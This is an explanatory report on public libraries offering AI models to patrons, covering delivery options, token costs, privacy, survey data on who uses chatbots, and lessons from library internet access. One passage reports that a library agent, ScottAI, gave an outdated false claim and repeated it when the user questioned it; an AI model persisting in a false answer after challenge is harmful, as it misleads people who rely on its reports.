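# Public libraries and civic institutions as providers of AI access

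## What it would mean for a library to provide AI

A town, county or other public body funds a public library so that anyone can use books and other sources of information without paying for each use. Some librarians, technologists and governments want libraries and similar civic institutions to do the same for artificial intelligence, by choosing suitable AI models, paying for them collectively and letting people use them free. A few libraries have begun, and some governments have started national programmes. Most of the difficulties arise because a model differs from a book, so libraries again face questions they settled long ago for print, such as who pays, who selects, and who may know what a library user has been reading.

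The library system of Weber County, Utah, illustrates the ordinary work of a public library. It has five branches and about 18,000 visitors a week (Nielsen, 2026, *Weber County Library System rolls out BrAIny AI program at all branches*). In 2025 it lent 2.5 million books and hosted 161,000 one-hour sessions on its public computers. Librarians choose what is worth having, and the library buys a copy once and lends it free to many people in turn. Staff teach people how to find and judge information, and they keep what each person reads private. The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* repeats the profession's promise of "privacy and confidentiality with respect to information sought or received". Weber County Library System's *Privacy Notice* cites a Utah statute that protects reading, borrowing and research activity from unauthorised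 disclosure.

### Models and tokens

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write, summarise, translate and answer questions. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the process of repeatedly adjusting these numbers using examples. Inference happens after training, each time someone types a question. A computer runs the question through the weights to calculate how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats. Every answer uses computing time that someone has to pay for.

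The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. AI companies usually charge developers per million tokens, and they charge more for the text that comes out than for the text that goes in. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Some models also generate reasoning that the user never sees, and OpenAI bills it as output, so a two-line answer can cost more than its length suggests.

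The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through servers it controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) calls Astra a frontier model and offers the cheaper Sol for everyday work. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A library that runs its own model therefore gives up some capability, though less than one might expect.

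### Four ways to provide a model

Suppose a tenant walks into a library with an eviction notice, no lawyer and a few days to respond. According to a class blog at Stanford Law School, a missing or incorrect entry on such a notice can give the tenant a defence and may get the lawsuit dismissed.

People already take legal problems to chatbots. In *The new public defender*, Marcus describes how Lynn White of Long Beach, California, lost an eviction case with a court-appointed lawyer and then appealed without one. She used ChatGPT and Perplexity to examine the judge's decisions and draft responses, and got the eviction overturned, avoiding more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. The article also reports that a California lawyer was fined $10,000 for an appeal in which 21 of the 23 citations were invented.

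A small test shows what advice the tenant might get without a library's help. Ross (2026), in *AI & tenancy advice*, published by a tenants' organisation in New South Wales, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about a landlord who wanted to move back in and had given 41 days' notice by text message. All three were broadly right but made mistakes that could harm a tenant. ChatGPT and Copilot implied that the notice period was always 90 days, when for some tenants it is 60. Gemini added a requirement for a statutory declaration that its own sources did not mention. ChatGPT also did not explain that a tenant does not have to leave until a tribunal orders it. Ross tested only one question, in March 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since, so the test illustrates the kinds of error better than it measures how often they occur.

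The simplest option for a library is to buy a subscription. In *A.I. should be free at public libraries*, the technology ethicist Matthew Gaudet (2026) puts the price of a full-featured plan at $20 to $200 a month. The Public AI Libraries Project, a nonprofit run by technologists and librarians, offers libraries a bundle of chat, coding and media tools, also based on shared access. With a commercial plan, the tenant can upload the notice at a library computer and use a stronger model than the free one. The notice also goes to the company's servers, under the company's terms. If patrons share one account, the library has to make sure the next person cannot open the tenant's conversation.

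A library can instead build its own interface to hosted models. The tenant types a question into a page with the library's name on it, software sends the question to an AI company's servers, and the library pays by the token. The library writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. These could tell the model to ask which state the tenant lives in and to give the number of the local legal aid office. The library can also remove names before sending the text to the company, and switch suppliers with less disruption to patrons. It needs staff who can build and maintain the system, though, and connecting a model to good sources does not guarantee good answers. Carnegie Mellon University's libraries built an agent called ScottAI that searches library sources. CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) reports that ScottAI told a user,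 based on a 2019 news item, that the libraries had an audiobook streaming service, and repeated the claim when the user questioned it. An answer based on an outdated page about notice periods would do a tenant more harm.

Weber County chose a third form, running open models on machines inside its own library buildings. Its service, BrAIny, began to reach the branches in June 2026. Nielsen reports that Bryant Reeder, the library system's IT manager, told a local club that conversations never leave the library's network and that staff cannot open a patron's account. Our tenant could type in the whole notice without a company receiving it. But BrAIny has no internet access, so it cannot check whether the legislature changed the eviction rules last spring, and Reeder says commercial tools are more powerful. Running open models does not require specialized hardware. OCUL's *Open-Weight AI Models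 for Local and Private Use* (2026), from a consortium of Ontario university libraries, describes models that run on a workstation or even a laptop.

The fourth form is a national service, in which a government runs or commissions one AI service for all residents, as South Korea's programme aims to do. The tenant could use it at home, and the library would mainly help people who get stuck. A national body can afford engineers that a county cannot, and could fit the service to the country's own housing law. But the tenant's questions would go to a service accountable to the state, which is awkward if the landlord is a public housing authority.

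### How far a model resembles a book

A printed tenants' handbook contains the same words for every reader. A librarian can read it, or a review of it, before buying. Once it is on the shelf, each loan costs little more than the staff time to check it out.

A model composes a new answer each time, picking each token from a range of probable ones. Two tenants with the same notice may therefore get different advice, and no librarian has seen either answer beforehand. A library can vet the model's general behaviour by asking it sample questions and marking the answers against a checklist, much as Ross did with five points that a good answer had to contain. The results are evidence of quality, but a tenant's question may well fall outside the sample.

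Inspection is harder still with closed models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), a paper about research methods, defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, applies a hidden procedure and returns text. The hidden procedure may include several models, as well as steps before and after them. The paper contrasts this with open-weight models, whose users can obtain the complete weights and see the full set of probabilities behind an answer. People can't read weights as they would a book, but they can use them to test the same unchanged model repeatedly.

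A company can also change a hosted model at any time, so a library's evaluation from March may describe a product that no longer exists in June. ALA recommends reviewing AI search and recommendation features regularly and after every major vendor change, and the same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Like a book, an open-weight model on the library's own disk stays the same until the library replaces it, but it also goes out of date.

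The third difference is cost. Suppose the notice and the question come to 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens, and the answer with its hidden reasoning comes to 3,000 tokens. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the September price of the small GPT-6 Luna as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the exchange would cost about a sixth of a cent. At the frontier rates of $8 and $40 in ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), it would cost nearly 14 cents, eighty times as much. If each of Weber County's 161,000 computer sessions included one such exchange, the yearly bill would be about $270 with Luna and about $21,900 with Astra. Real use would cost more, since people ask follow-up questions and upload whole leases.

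Prices are also falling fast. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of inference has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. The estimate is for a fixed level of performance, so a library that always offers the newest frontier model will keep paying frontier prices. The bill also rises as more people use the service, which makes budgeting awkward. A local machine avoids per-token charges but can serve only a limited number of people at once.

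For these reasons, comparing AI to a library book helps explain a library's duties but describes the product poorly. The Public AI Libraries Project compares its own offer to a database subscription, which also changes over time and ends when the library stops paying. In *How Library Science Principles Power Community AI Literacy*, Ruiz-Vazquez (2026), who manages staff at a branch library in Austin, Texas, proposes that librarians vet AI tools as they vet reference works, and publish a registry of each tool's privacy terms, known failures and suitable uses. Patrons would still have to check each answer themselves, because the vetting covers only the tool.

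### The arguments for provision

The most common argument is equal opportunity. Ruiz-Vazquez observes that companies increasingly keep their best models behind subscriptions, and concludes that the library, which equalised access to books and then to the internet, must do the same for AI. Gaudet, writing in the Jesuit review America Magazine, adds that people without AI often face institutions that already use it. Health insurers generate claim denials with it while patients appeal by hand, and debt collectors use it to pursue people who have no such help. The argument is stronger the more paid tools outperform free ones on the tasks that poorer patrons bring. Weber County's BrAIny complicates it because BrAIny is weaker than the commercial products. Its advantages over a free chatbot are privacy, no usage limit and a member of staff nearby.

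A second reason is AI literacy, the ability to use these tools well and judge their output. ALA wants libraries to teach patrons how to verify AI-generated claims, protect personal information and decide when to avoid AI. Some libraries have started teaching classes on AI. WebJunction, a training site for library staff, describes one in Santa Clara, California, on AI tools for job seekers. A library could teach such a class with free chatbots, so literacy alone is a modest reason to buy a model. Reeder argues, however, that people learn by finishing real work, which the limits on free versions tend to interrupt.

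Others care most about public control. In *Libraries and Archives, a Natural Home for Language Models*, Doiel (2026) argues that a few well-financed companies now shape the technology for profit, and that libraries, with their good data and habit of public service, should curate and even create models themselves. Doiel sees little gain in renting computing from the same companies, and prefers small models for well-defined subjects on affordable machines. This conflicts with the equal-opportunity argument. A library that wants a tenant to have the same quality of AI as the landlord's lawyer will buy a frontier subscription, which gives public money and new users to the companies Doiel wants libraries to get away from.

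Gaudet proposed in July 2026 that AI companies license full-featured versions of their tools to every public library in the United States for free. Gaudet argues in America Magazine that the companies built their products on the open internet, digitised books, journalism, Wikipedia and the everyday writing of hundreds of millions of people who neither consented nor were paid. In Gaudet's view, anyone who extracts great value from a shared inheritance owes something to the community that produced it, so free library access would be "fair compensation" rather than charity.

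The premise about payment needs a qualification, since some authors have received money through the settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case that Dan Cohen discusses in the newsletter Humane Ingenuity. *Research Library Collections and AI* also reports that the Library Copyright Alliance, which advocates for libraries, holds that training on copyrighted works is fair use. If that is right, the companies needed no permission. Gaudet can accept that, because a lawful use may still create a moral debt.

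Gaudet's argument makes a good case that AI companies owe the public something, but a weaker one that they should provide it as free access to their own products through libraries. A novelist in Nigeria whose work went into the training data gains nothing from a terminal in Ohio, and a tax on AI companies would also compensate the public, with money it could spend as it liked. Libraries are still a sensible recipient, because the claim concerns a common inheritance and they are a common institution. They also have a grievance of their own. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) describes swarms of bots that scrape digital library collections and drive up the cost of keeping them online. But a free licence costs a company less than its list price, may win it future customers, and lasts only as long as the agreement does.

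### The main objections

- A model can state a false rule fluently, and the library's name on the screen may make people readier to believe it.
- Questions put to a hosted model reach a company that does not share the librarian's duty of confidentiality.
- Money for AI comes out of the same budget as books and staff.
- Free chatbots already exist, so a library may pay for something that most patrons can get without it.
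- A public institution that trains people on a company's product recruits customers for that company.
- Data centres use energy and water, and ALA asks libraries to count that cost before they adopt anything.
- Access depends on care and service from people, a view of librarianship that the AI-critical newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 contrasts with the belief that technology alone can supply it.
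- Some librarians would rather refuse AI, which ALA treats as a legitimate professional choice.

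## Who lacks access to AI, and what they lack

Whether a library should pay for AI tools that people can already get free depends on what those people lack. Researchers who study the digital divide, the unequal spread of digital technology and its benefits, distinguish three levels of it. Some people have no device or no connection. Others have both but lack the skill or habit of using them. Others use the technology regularly but still benefit less than other people do. Among tenants with eviction notices, for example, one might have no way to reach a chatbot, another might have a phone but never have thought of showing the notice to a chatbot, and a third might get a sound answer but have nobody to help file it with the court.

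### Devices and connections

A free chatbot requires only a phone or computer with internet access, and most Americans have one. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US adults between February and June 2025 and found that 91% had a smartphone and 78% had broadband at home. The sample was 5,022 people, according to eMarketer's *US Adults Who Are Dependent on Smartphones for Internet Access* (2026). The share with home broadband was 80% in 2023, so it has stopped growing.

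The income gap in home broadband is large and shows no sign of closing. Briefly's *Youngest, poorest Americans most likely not to have home internet* reports Pew figures showing that about 54% of the lowest-income group subscribed in 2025, down from 57% the year before, while subscriptions among households with six-figure incomes rose from 92% to 94%. These yearly changes may be sampling noise, but the 40-point gap is too large to be. Some people who have a connection struggle to afford it. AARP, an American organisation for older people, found that 90% of adults aged 50 and over have high-speed internet at home and that 64% feel at least some financial strain from the bill, according to the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *AARP Release Reports on Broadband Affordability and Digital Skills Among Older Adults* (2026).

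A phone is enough for asking a chatbot a question, but it is a poor tool for checking the chatbot's summary against a twelve-page lease or writing a reply to a court. Libraries have provided computers and internet connections for such work for decades, so this is the part of the AI divide they are best equipped to address.

In poorer countries the basics matter more. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity and connectivity among the obstacles to AI there. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI by taking usage data from its own products and adjusting for each country's devices and internet access. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft (2026) put use at 22.9% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 13.1% in the Global South. By the second quarter of 2026 the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to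 a Chinese news account of Microsoft's latest report, 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026). The gap widened from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, as news coverage reports, but use grew at nearly the same rate in both groups, by 26% in the North and 24% in the South.

Patrons also lack full access to AI when models write their language badly. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) links Japan's recent growth in use to models' improved Japanese. 凤凰网 reports that Japan then had the largest relative increase in use of any economy in the second quarter, from 22.5% to 24.7%. A library can test several models in the languages its patrons speak, such as Somali or Vietnamese, and choose accordingly.

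### Who uses AI

Published figures for AI use vary widely, mainly because they count different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of individuals. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* draws on a US Census Bureau survey that asked about everyone in the household. The survey's sample size comes from the Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) covers the European Union, and its sample size comes from Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* applies the company's usage estimates to American counties.

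| Source | When | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Ever using a chatbot | 49% |
| USAFacts | June 2025 | About 30,000 US households | Anyone in the household using AI in the past two months | 57% |
| Eurostat | 2025 | About 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU | Using generative AI in the past three months | 33% |
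| Microsoft | Early 2026 | US working-age population | Using a generative AI product in the period | Over 30% |

The levels aren't comparable, but the differences between groups are similar everywhere. In the Pew survey, 41% of lower-income adults use chatbots, against 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. Richer people also tend to be better educated, so the income gap could reflect schooling. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, uses a regression on 7,209 adults from the Census data to estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others fixed. Use rose strongly with both education and income, and fell with age.

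The education gap is similar in Europe, where Eurostat found that 49% of highly educated people use generative AI, against 22% of those with little or no formal education. Use rises with income less consistently. People in the richest households use it most in 22 EU countries, but those in the poorest households do in Belgium and Slovakia, according to Euronews (2026). Students may partly explain this, since they are the heaviest users in every country with data and often have little money.

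The widest gap is between age groups. Among Americans, 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. In the EU, use ranges from 64% among people aged 16 to 24 to 7% among those aged 65 to 74. Gottfried and colleagues found use rising in every age group. Americans in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with the young, but the oldest have not, and 30% of the oldest have heard nothing about chatbots.

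American women are now almost as likely as men to use chatbots, but they use them less regularly and feel less confident with them. The gap in use shrank from 11 percentage points in 2024 to 3 by February 2026. However, 27% of men use chatbots daily, compared with 20% of women, and 22% of men feel very or extremely confident with them, compared with 15% of women.

Chatbot use follows a different pattern by race than by income. Black and Hispanic adults (both 49%) use chatbots about as much as White adults (46%). Asian adults use them far more (70%), though Pew interviewed Asian adults only in English. A library that assumes AI access is unequal by race in the same way as by income would therefore misdirect some of its effort.

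AI use in the United States varies widely by place. Microsoft puts it at 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.7% in counties around smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones. Counties with many residents aged 18 to 24 average 28.6%, against 20.3% elsewhere, and some college towns rival the leading countries. A nearby technology industry seems to matter less, since use is higher in Texas (35.4%) than in California (34.1%), as Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) also reports a gap in trust, with more than half of urban respondents thinking AI is likely to act in the public interest, compared with under 40% of rural ones. Lower trust could be a cause of low use or a result of it, because people tend to distrust what they have never tried.

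Some of these geographical gaps are narrowing. The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index found that the five American states with the most use of its Claude models per person accounted for 30% of per-person use in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026. At that rate, the states would reach rough equality in five to nine years, longer than the company's earlier estimate of two to five. Use became more concentrated between countries, with the top 20's share rising from 45% to 48%. An earlier edition found that national income per person explains most of the unevenness between countries, while the mix of occupations plays a large part within the United States. Rural counties can stay behind even as states converge, and Microsoft's county figures can't yet show whether rural America is catching up because the company has published them only once.

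Access to AI among disabled people is harder to measure. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) surveyed adults with various disabilities and a comparison group without disabilities, and offered the questions in plain language. But it recruited only people who already used AI at least occasionally. The survey can therefore compare users' experiences, though it can't show how many disabled people are excluded from using AI.

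### Why people stay away

There is little survey evidence that price keeps people from using chatbots, which is the barrier a free library service would most obviously remove. Eurostat asked Europeans who don't use generative AI for their main reason. Most (64%) felt no need for it, 14% weren't sure how to use it, 9% didn't know it existed and 7% worried about privacy or security. That leaves about 6% for all other reasons, including cost.

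The American evidence is less decisive on cost, because Pew gave non-users five possible reasons for not using AI and price was not among them. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and the next most common reasons were worries about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use it. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and 5% thought it highly likely.

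Many people who say they have "no need" for chatbots have looked at them, or read about them, and reasonably decided to do without. Others have never seen one explain a benefits letter, so they can't know whether they would want that. Some of the survey results support this second explanation for poorer people in particular. Among lower-income Americans, 20% have heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of those with upper incomes, and people can't be uninterested in something they haven't heard of. Still, most people in both groups have heard of chatbots, and a library that treated them all as uninformed would be wrong and would annoy them.

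Putting a free AI tool on a library computer would do little for people who are unconvinced by AI, because they would ignore it, or for people who know little about AI, because they wouldn't know what the tool was for. A librarian who is already helping someone with a form could take two minutes to show them how a chatbot handles it, and let them judge whether it is useful.

### What free chatbots leave out

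The evidence so far supports the objection that a library would be paying for what people can already get. Half of American adults use chatbots, most of the rest could but don't want to, and few non-users seem to be held back by price. If price matters, it must matter mainly to people who already use free versions and want more.

Parks Associates, a market research firm, found that only 16% of US households with internet use a paid version of an AI application, about 20 million households. Roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. Together, these figures suggest that many daily users rely on free plans, although one figure counts households and the other counts adults, and some people have a paid plan through an employer. Gaudet puts the cheapest subscriptions at $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is a lot for a household that already struggles to pay its internet bill.

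Companies have good reason to make free plans worse than paid ones, since they pay for the computing behind every free answer. A company can reduce that cost by giving free users a smaller model or fewer questions, and can recover some of it through advertising or by using their conversations to improve its products. It can also reserve agent features, which let a model carry out a long task by itself, for subscribers. Plans change often, so a library comparing them needs to check these details on the day it buys.

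For a tenant facing eviction, a free plan's cap on questions may matter most. Someone who wants a recipe would never notice the cap, but an eviction case involves a notice, a lease, perhaps a year of text messages and several drafts of a reply. The tenant might get good help with the notice and then be locked out until the next day, halfway through the reply.

The difference in model quality is harder to value. Anthropic reports that in February 2026, users with paid Claude accounts, which have access to every class of model, chose Opus, then the company's most capable class, for 51% of their use. They chose it more for programming (55%) than for educational tasks (45%), and generally more often for tasks associated with better-paid occupations. Their use of lesser models for the other half is only limited evidence that cheaper models are good enough for much of what a library patron would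 ask. As Anthropic points out, people also avoid the strongest model because it uses up their allowance faster. Their choices also reflect what they expected to be worth using, not whether the answers were better.

Ross found errors in three free chatbots, but here too, paid versions might have made the same errors. A library could test this for its own patrons at little cost. It could collect fifty questions that people have brought to the desk, put each to a free plan and a paid one, and have someone who knows the subject mark the answers without knowing which plan produced them. If the paid plan made no fewer serious mistakes, the library would only need to weigh its higher limits and other terms against the subscription fee, and might do better to spend the money on staff.

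### Who gains from using it

People who use the same chatbot don't benefit equally. In a Pew survey, 35% of American men and 25% of women said chatbots help their productivity. Among workers who had used AI on the job in the previous week, a quarter estimated that it saved them less than an hour and 31% estimated one to two hours, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). These are people's own estimates, and they may not subtract the time spent correcting a fluent but wrong draft.

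To see whether experience improves results, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, using a sample of a million conversations from a week in February 2026. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They might simply have brought easier or more suitable tasks, so the researchers compared people within the same narrow kind of task, which reduced the gap to about 3 points. When they also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

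Those results are consistent with people learning by doing, but there are other possible explanations. People who signed up early may have already been more skilled, and people who got poor results may have given up, leaving mostly successful users in the data. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. Claude also rated whether each conversation had succeeded, and a model can rate a confident wrong answer as a success. Testing whether teaching helps would require teaching a randomly chosen half of a group of new users, then comparing both halves' results on real tasks, marked by people who know the right answers. Libraries with waiting lists for AI classes are well placed to do this because they could assign the first places by lottery.

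Experienced users more often work back and forth with the model and are much less likely to hand over a whole task and accept the result, which may help explain any advantage they have. A librarian can teach that habit. It would matter more to a tenant with a few days to respond than to most people, because the tenant doesn't have six months to pick it up. If the advantage of experience is real, the gap between early and later users will keep growing for a while, even after everyone has the same tools.

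Learning to check answers is a separate skill and possibly a more important one. USAFacts reports that people in 35% of American households use AI to find information, while only 14% of people trust what it finds. Distrust is useful only if it leads someone to check the answer before acting on it, for example by looking up the rule on a court's website. Some people can't easily check. AFB cites earlier research in which the experts consulted expected AI that describes pictures to make mistakes its users wouldn't notice. This is a particular danger for blind people, who may have no other way to see the picture. A person nearby who can look at it would solve that problem, but better instructions to the model wouldn't.

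How much people benefit from AI also depends on circumstances outside the conversation. The World Bank argues that countries differ in their ability to turn access into jobs, productivity and public services because their skills, management and institutions differ. It recommends cheap models built for particular tasks and local languages over attempts to build frontier ones. The argument also applies to individuals. A worker with a cooperative employer can turn saved time into better work or a shorter day. A tenant who learns that a notice is defective gains nothing until a court hears about it, and may need a lawyer, bus fare and a day off work to bring the case.

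### What a library could change

Access alone would help people who already know what they want from AI and can't get it. Some have only a phone and need a proper screen and keyboard for a few hours. Others need more than a free plan offers and can't afford a paid one. A library can provide the equipment and the subscription, then largely let both groups work on their own, as it does with people who use its printers. The income gap in broadband isn't closing by itself, so the first group will probably need this help for years. The second group's need will shrink if free plans improve and grow if companies cut them back.

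Some people need teaching because they don't know that chatbots exist, don't know how to start, or trust chatbots' answers too much. Eurostat's figures show that about 67% of Europeans aged 16 to 74 don't use generative AI, and that 23% of those either don't know about it or aren't sure how to use it, which is roughly 15% of everyone in that age group. A better model wouldn't help these people, but an hour with a librarian and a free chatbot might help a good deal. The estimate leaves out people who use chatbots badly, who may well be more numerous. AARP's findings suggest that lessons for older people should begin with online medical appointments and spotting scams. The Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative reports that older people feel much less confident with these than with everyday tasks such as online banking.

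By the same arithmetic, about 43% of Europeans don't use generative AI mainly because they feel no need to. A library can show them what the technology does, and some will change their minds, but the library shouldn't set a target for how many. People who understand what is on offer and decline it don't have an access problem, and a library that counted them as unserved would end up promoting a product.

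## What free computers and internet in libraries achieved

American libraries have tried to close a technology gap before, by offering visitors internet access. Only 28% of them did so in 1996, but almost every branch did by 2010. Library AI services such as Weber County's BrAIny are only months old, so libraries' experience with the internet is the best available evidence of whether they reach people who are left out. The comparison is fairly close because patrons came to the same buildings and asked the same staff for help, and many could already get internet access elsewhere.

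### Who used the computers

In 2009, for *Opportunity for All* (2010), Becker, Crandall and colleagues telephoned a random sample of 3,176 people, of whom 1,131 had gone online at a library in the previous 12 months. They also collected 44,881 web questionnaires from patrons of 401 library systems, and interviewed patrons, staff and officials in Baltimore, Oakland, Fayetteville in Arkansas and Marshalltown in Iowa. A questionnaire on a library's own computers and website mostly reaches the keenest users, so the researchers weighted the answers to match the telephone sample and national figures. The Gates Foundation and the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), the federal agency for libraries, paid for the study. Both had also supported library computers, so they had some interest in positive findings.

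The study estimated that 77 million people, 32% of Americans aged 14 and over, had used a library's computers or Wi-Fi to get online in the previous year. Among people in households below the poverty line, the share was 44%. The odds of using the service were 2.68 times as high for people just above that line as for people with incomes more than three times the poverty level. The ratio of the odds is larger than the ratio of the usage rates. For example, if 25% of the higher-income group used the service, 2.68 times the odds would mean that about 47% of the lower-income group did.

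So the service did reach poor people, but it missed many. People below the poverty line were less likely than others to visit a library, though those who did visit came more often. An AI model on a library computer will miss the same people unless staff take it to places where those people already go, such as a food bank or a housing office.

More than three-quarters of the people who went online at a library could also do so at home, at work or elsewhere, so at most about 19 million depended on the library. Of those with other access, some came for a faster connection or technical help, some were competing with their family for one computer, and others wanted a quiet place to work. Critics could fairly have objected that many users didn't need library internet, just as they object that free chatbots make library AI unnecessary. But someone who already has a chatbot on a phone might come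 to the library for the same reasons these internet users did.

Keeping in touch with other people was the most common purpose (60% of users), followed by education (42%), employment (40%) and health (37%). More than 26 million people looked for legal or government information or used government services, and 58% of them downloaded official forms. Nearly two-thirds of users went online partly to help somebody else, so the service reached more people than those who used the terminals.

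The evidence of benefit is weaker, because it comes from users' own reports. For example, 83% of people who had looked up diet and nutrition at the library said they had decided to change their diet, but many of them had presumably looked it up because they already meant to. Joseph, a 43-year-old in Oakland who couldn't afford internet at home, used the library's Wi-Fi to look for work. He got four interviews in a month and was hired the day before the researchers met him. The library plausibly helped, but he might have found a job without it, perhaps later or a worse one, and a survey of users can't measure that difference.

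Staff mattered as well as computers. Two-thirds of users had received help from employees or volunteers. Between 1998 and 2006, the average number of public computers in a library grew by more than 300%, while staffing and opening hours grew little or not at all. By 2009, 81% of libraries said they had too few computers, and 63% relied on their director or on staff who weren't IT professionals for technical support. Few of those libraries could have maintained their own AI system.

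People still use library computers a good deal. Nielsen's figure of 161,000 one-hour sessions in Weber County in 2025 is about one for every six visits, and staff helped many of those users. The county has roughly 270,000 residents, so that is about 0.6 sessions per person. The national rate in 2007 was twice that, with 357 million sessions, or about 1.2 for every American. One county can't establish a national decline, especially as libraries count sessions in different ways, but phones and home broadband are reasons to expect one.

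### More connections, same test scores

The clearest evidence on whether access improves results comes from schools. Since 1998 the federal E-Rate programme has given American schools and libraries discounts of 20% to 90% on internet connections, with the largest discounts for schools with the most poor students. Goolsbee and Guryan (2006), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, used data from California to estimate how schools responded to the discount, and so how many classrooms they would have connected without it.

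By the last year of the data, schools had about 68% more connected classrooms per teacher than they would have had without the E-Rate subsidy. *Government Internet Subsidies and Student Achievement* (Gorman 2003), which summarizes an earlier version of the research, reports that an average school had 24.4 connected classrooms with the subsidy and would have had 14.7 without it. Before E-Rate, the richest schools had almost 50% more connected classrooms per teacher than the poorest. Within a few years that gap had closed, and some poorer districts had overtaken richer ones.

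Goolsbee and Guryan found no significant effect on students' test scores, and Gorman specifies that this held for mathematics, reading and science. Goolsbee and Guryan warned that it might be too early to tell, because most teachers at the time described themselves as novices or completely inexperienced with computers. Standard tests may also miss what children learn online, and a real effect could be too small to detect.

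A later study makes the first of those explanations less convincing. Wallsten, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute, examined nearly every school in Florida from 2016 to 2019, after teachers had had two decades to get used to the internet. He found that the relationship between E-Rate money and the grades Florida gives its schools was "minuscule at best". By then, though, the subsidy was mostly making existing connections cheaper or faster, so the result is weak evidence about the value of a first connection.

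The schoolchildren in these studies had teachers and textbooks whether or not they had the internet. An adult with a court deadline and no other source of advice might gain much more from a connection. Even so, the Californian finding is a reason for caution about judging a library's AI service by the number of accounts it opens, because a subsidy can equalise access within a few years without changing outcomes.

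### New buildings and better reading

The evidence on libraries themselves is more encouraging. *The Returns to Public Library Investment* (Gilpin, Karger and Nencka, 2024) used data on nearly every public library in the United States to study what happens after a community spends heavily on its library. The spending went on new buildings and major renovations between 2009 and 2018, according to the American Economic Association's *The educational benefits of public libraries* (2024). The study aligned school districts by the year of their library project and tracked how their results then diverged from those of districts without one.

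Library visits, children's attendance at events and children's borrowing rose by 5% to 15% on average. Where the investment was at least $200 per student, reading scores in nearby school districts rose by 0.01 standard deviations at first and by 0.04 after seven years, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. This small gain is an average over every child in the district, including those who never went to the library, so the children who did go probably gained more.

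The method depends on the assumption that districts with and without new libraries would otherwise have developed alike. A prosperous, growing town might build a library and improve its schools in the same few years, and the effect of the better schools would then be attributed to the library. An earlier version of the paper, *The Returns to Public Library Investment* (Gilpin, Karger and Nencka, 2021), found no effect on mathematics scores, which helps to answer this concern because a general improvement in schools should have raised those too. The same version reported a reading gain of only 0.02 standard deviations from projects costing at least $1,000 per student, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain. House prices didn't change. If residents had valued a new library at far more than the taxes that paid for it, buyers should have bid up homes nearby.

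A new building brings children's rooms, books, story times and computers all at once, so the study can't separate their effects. The causal evidence is therefore limited to schoolchildren, and to the effects of school internet connections or whole libraries. For adults, Becker and colleagues showed that library computers were heavily used and that many users believed they helped. Libraries now starting AI services could learn more by opening them in some branches first and comparing results with the branches still waiting.

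### Who pays for the connection

Local taxpayers pay most of the cost. Gilpin and colleagues put local governments' spending on 15,427 public libraries at more than $12 billion a year. Local money is hard for the federal government to take away, but it tends to shrink when people need libraries most. Becker and colleagues described states and towns cutting library budgets and hours during the recession, while queues for the computers grew. Hernandez (2026), in *As budgets tighten, people are breaking out their library cards*, reported in November that some Americans struggling with high prices are again relying more on their libraries, this time for things such as streaming services and sewing machines.

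E-Rate is the main federal subsidy for library internet access. Broadband Breakfast's *Schools, Libraries Fight to Preserve E-Rate in Major Battle at FCC* (2026) describes it as a $2.5 billion programme that serves more than 100,000 schools and 11,000 libraries. Consumers pay for it through fees on their phone bills. It covers a building's internet connection and the Wi-Fi and equipment inside, so a library could not use it to buy an AI subscription. Patrons would, however, reach most AI services over a connection it subsidises. Libraries that take E-Rate discounts must also filter what minors can see online.

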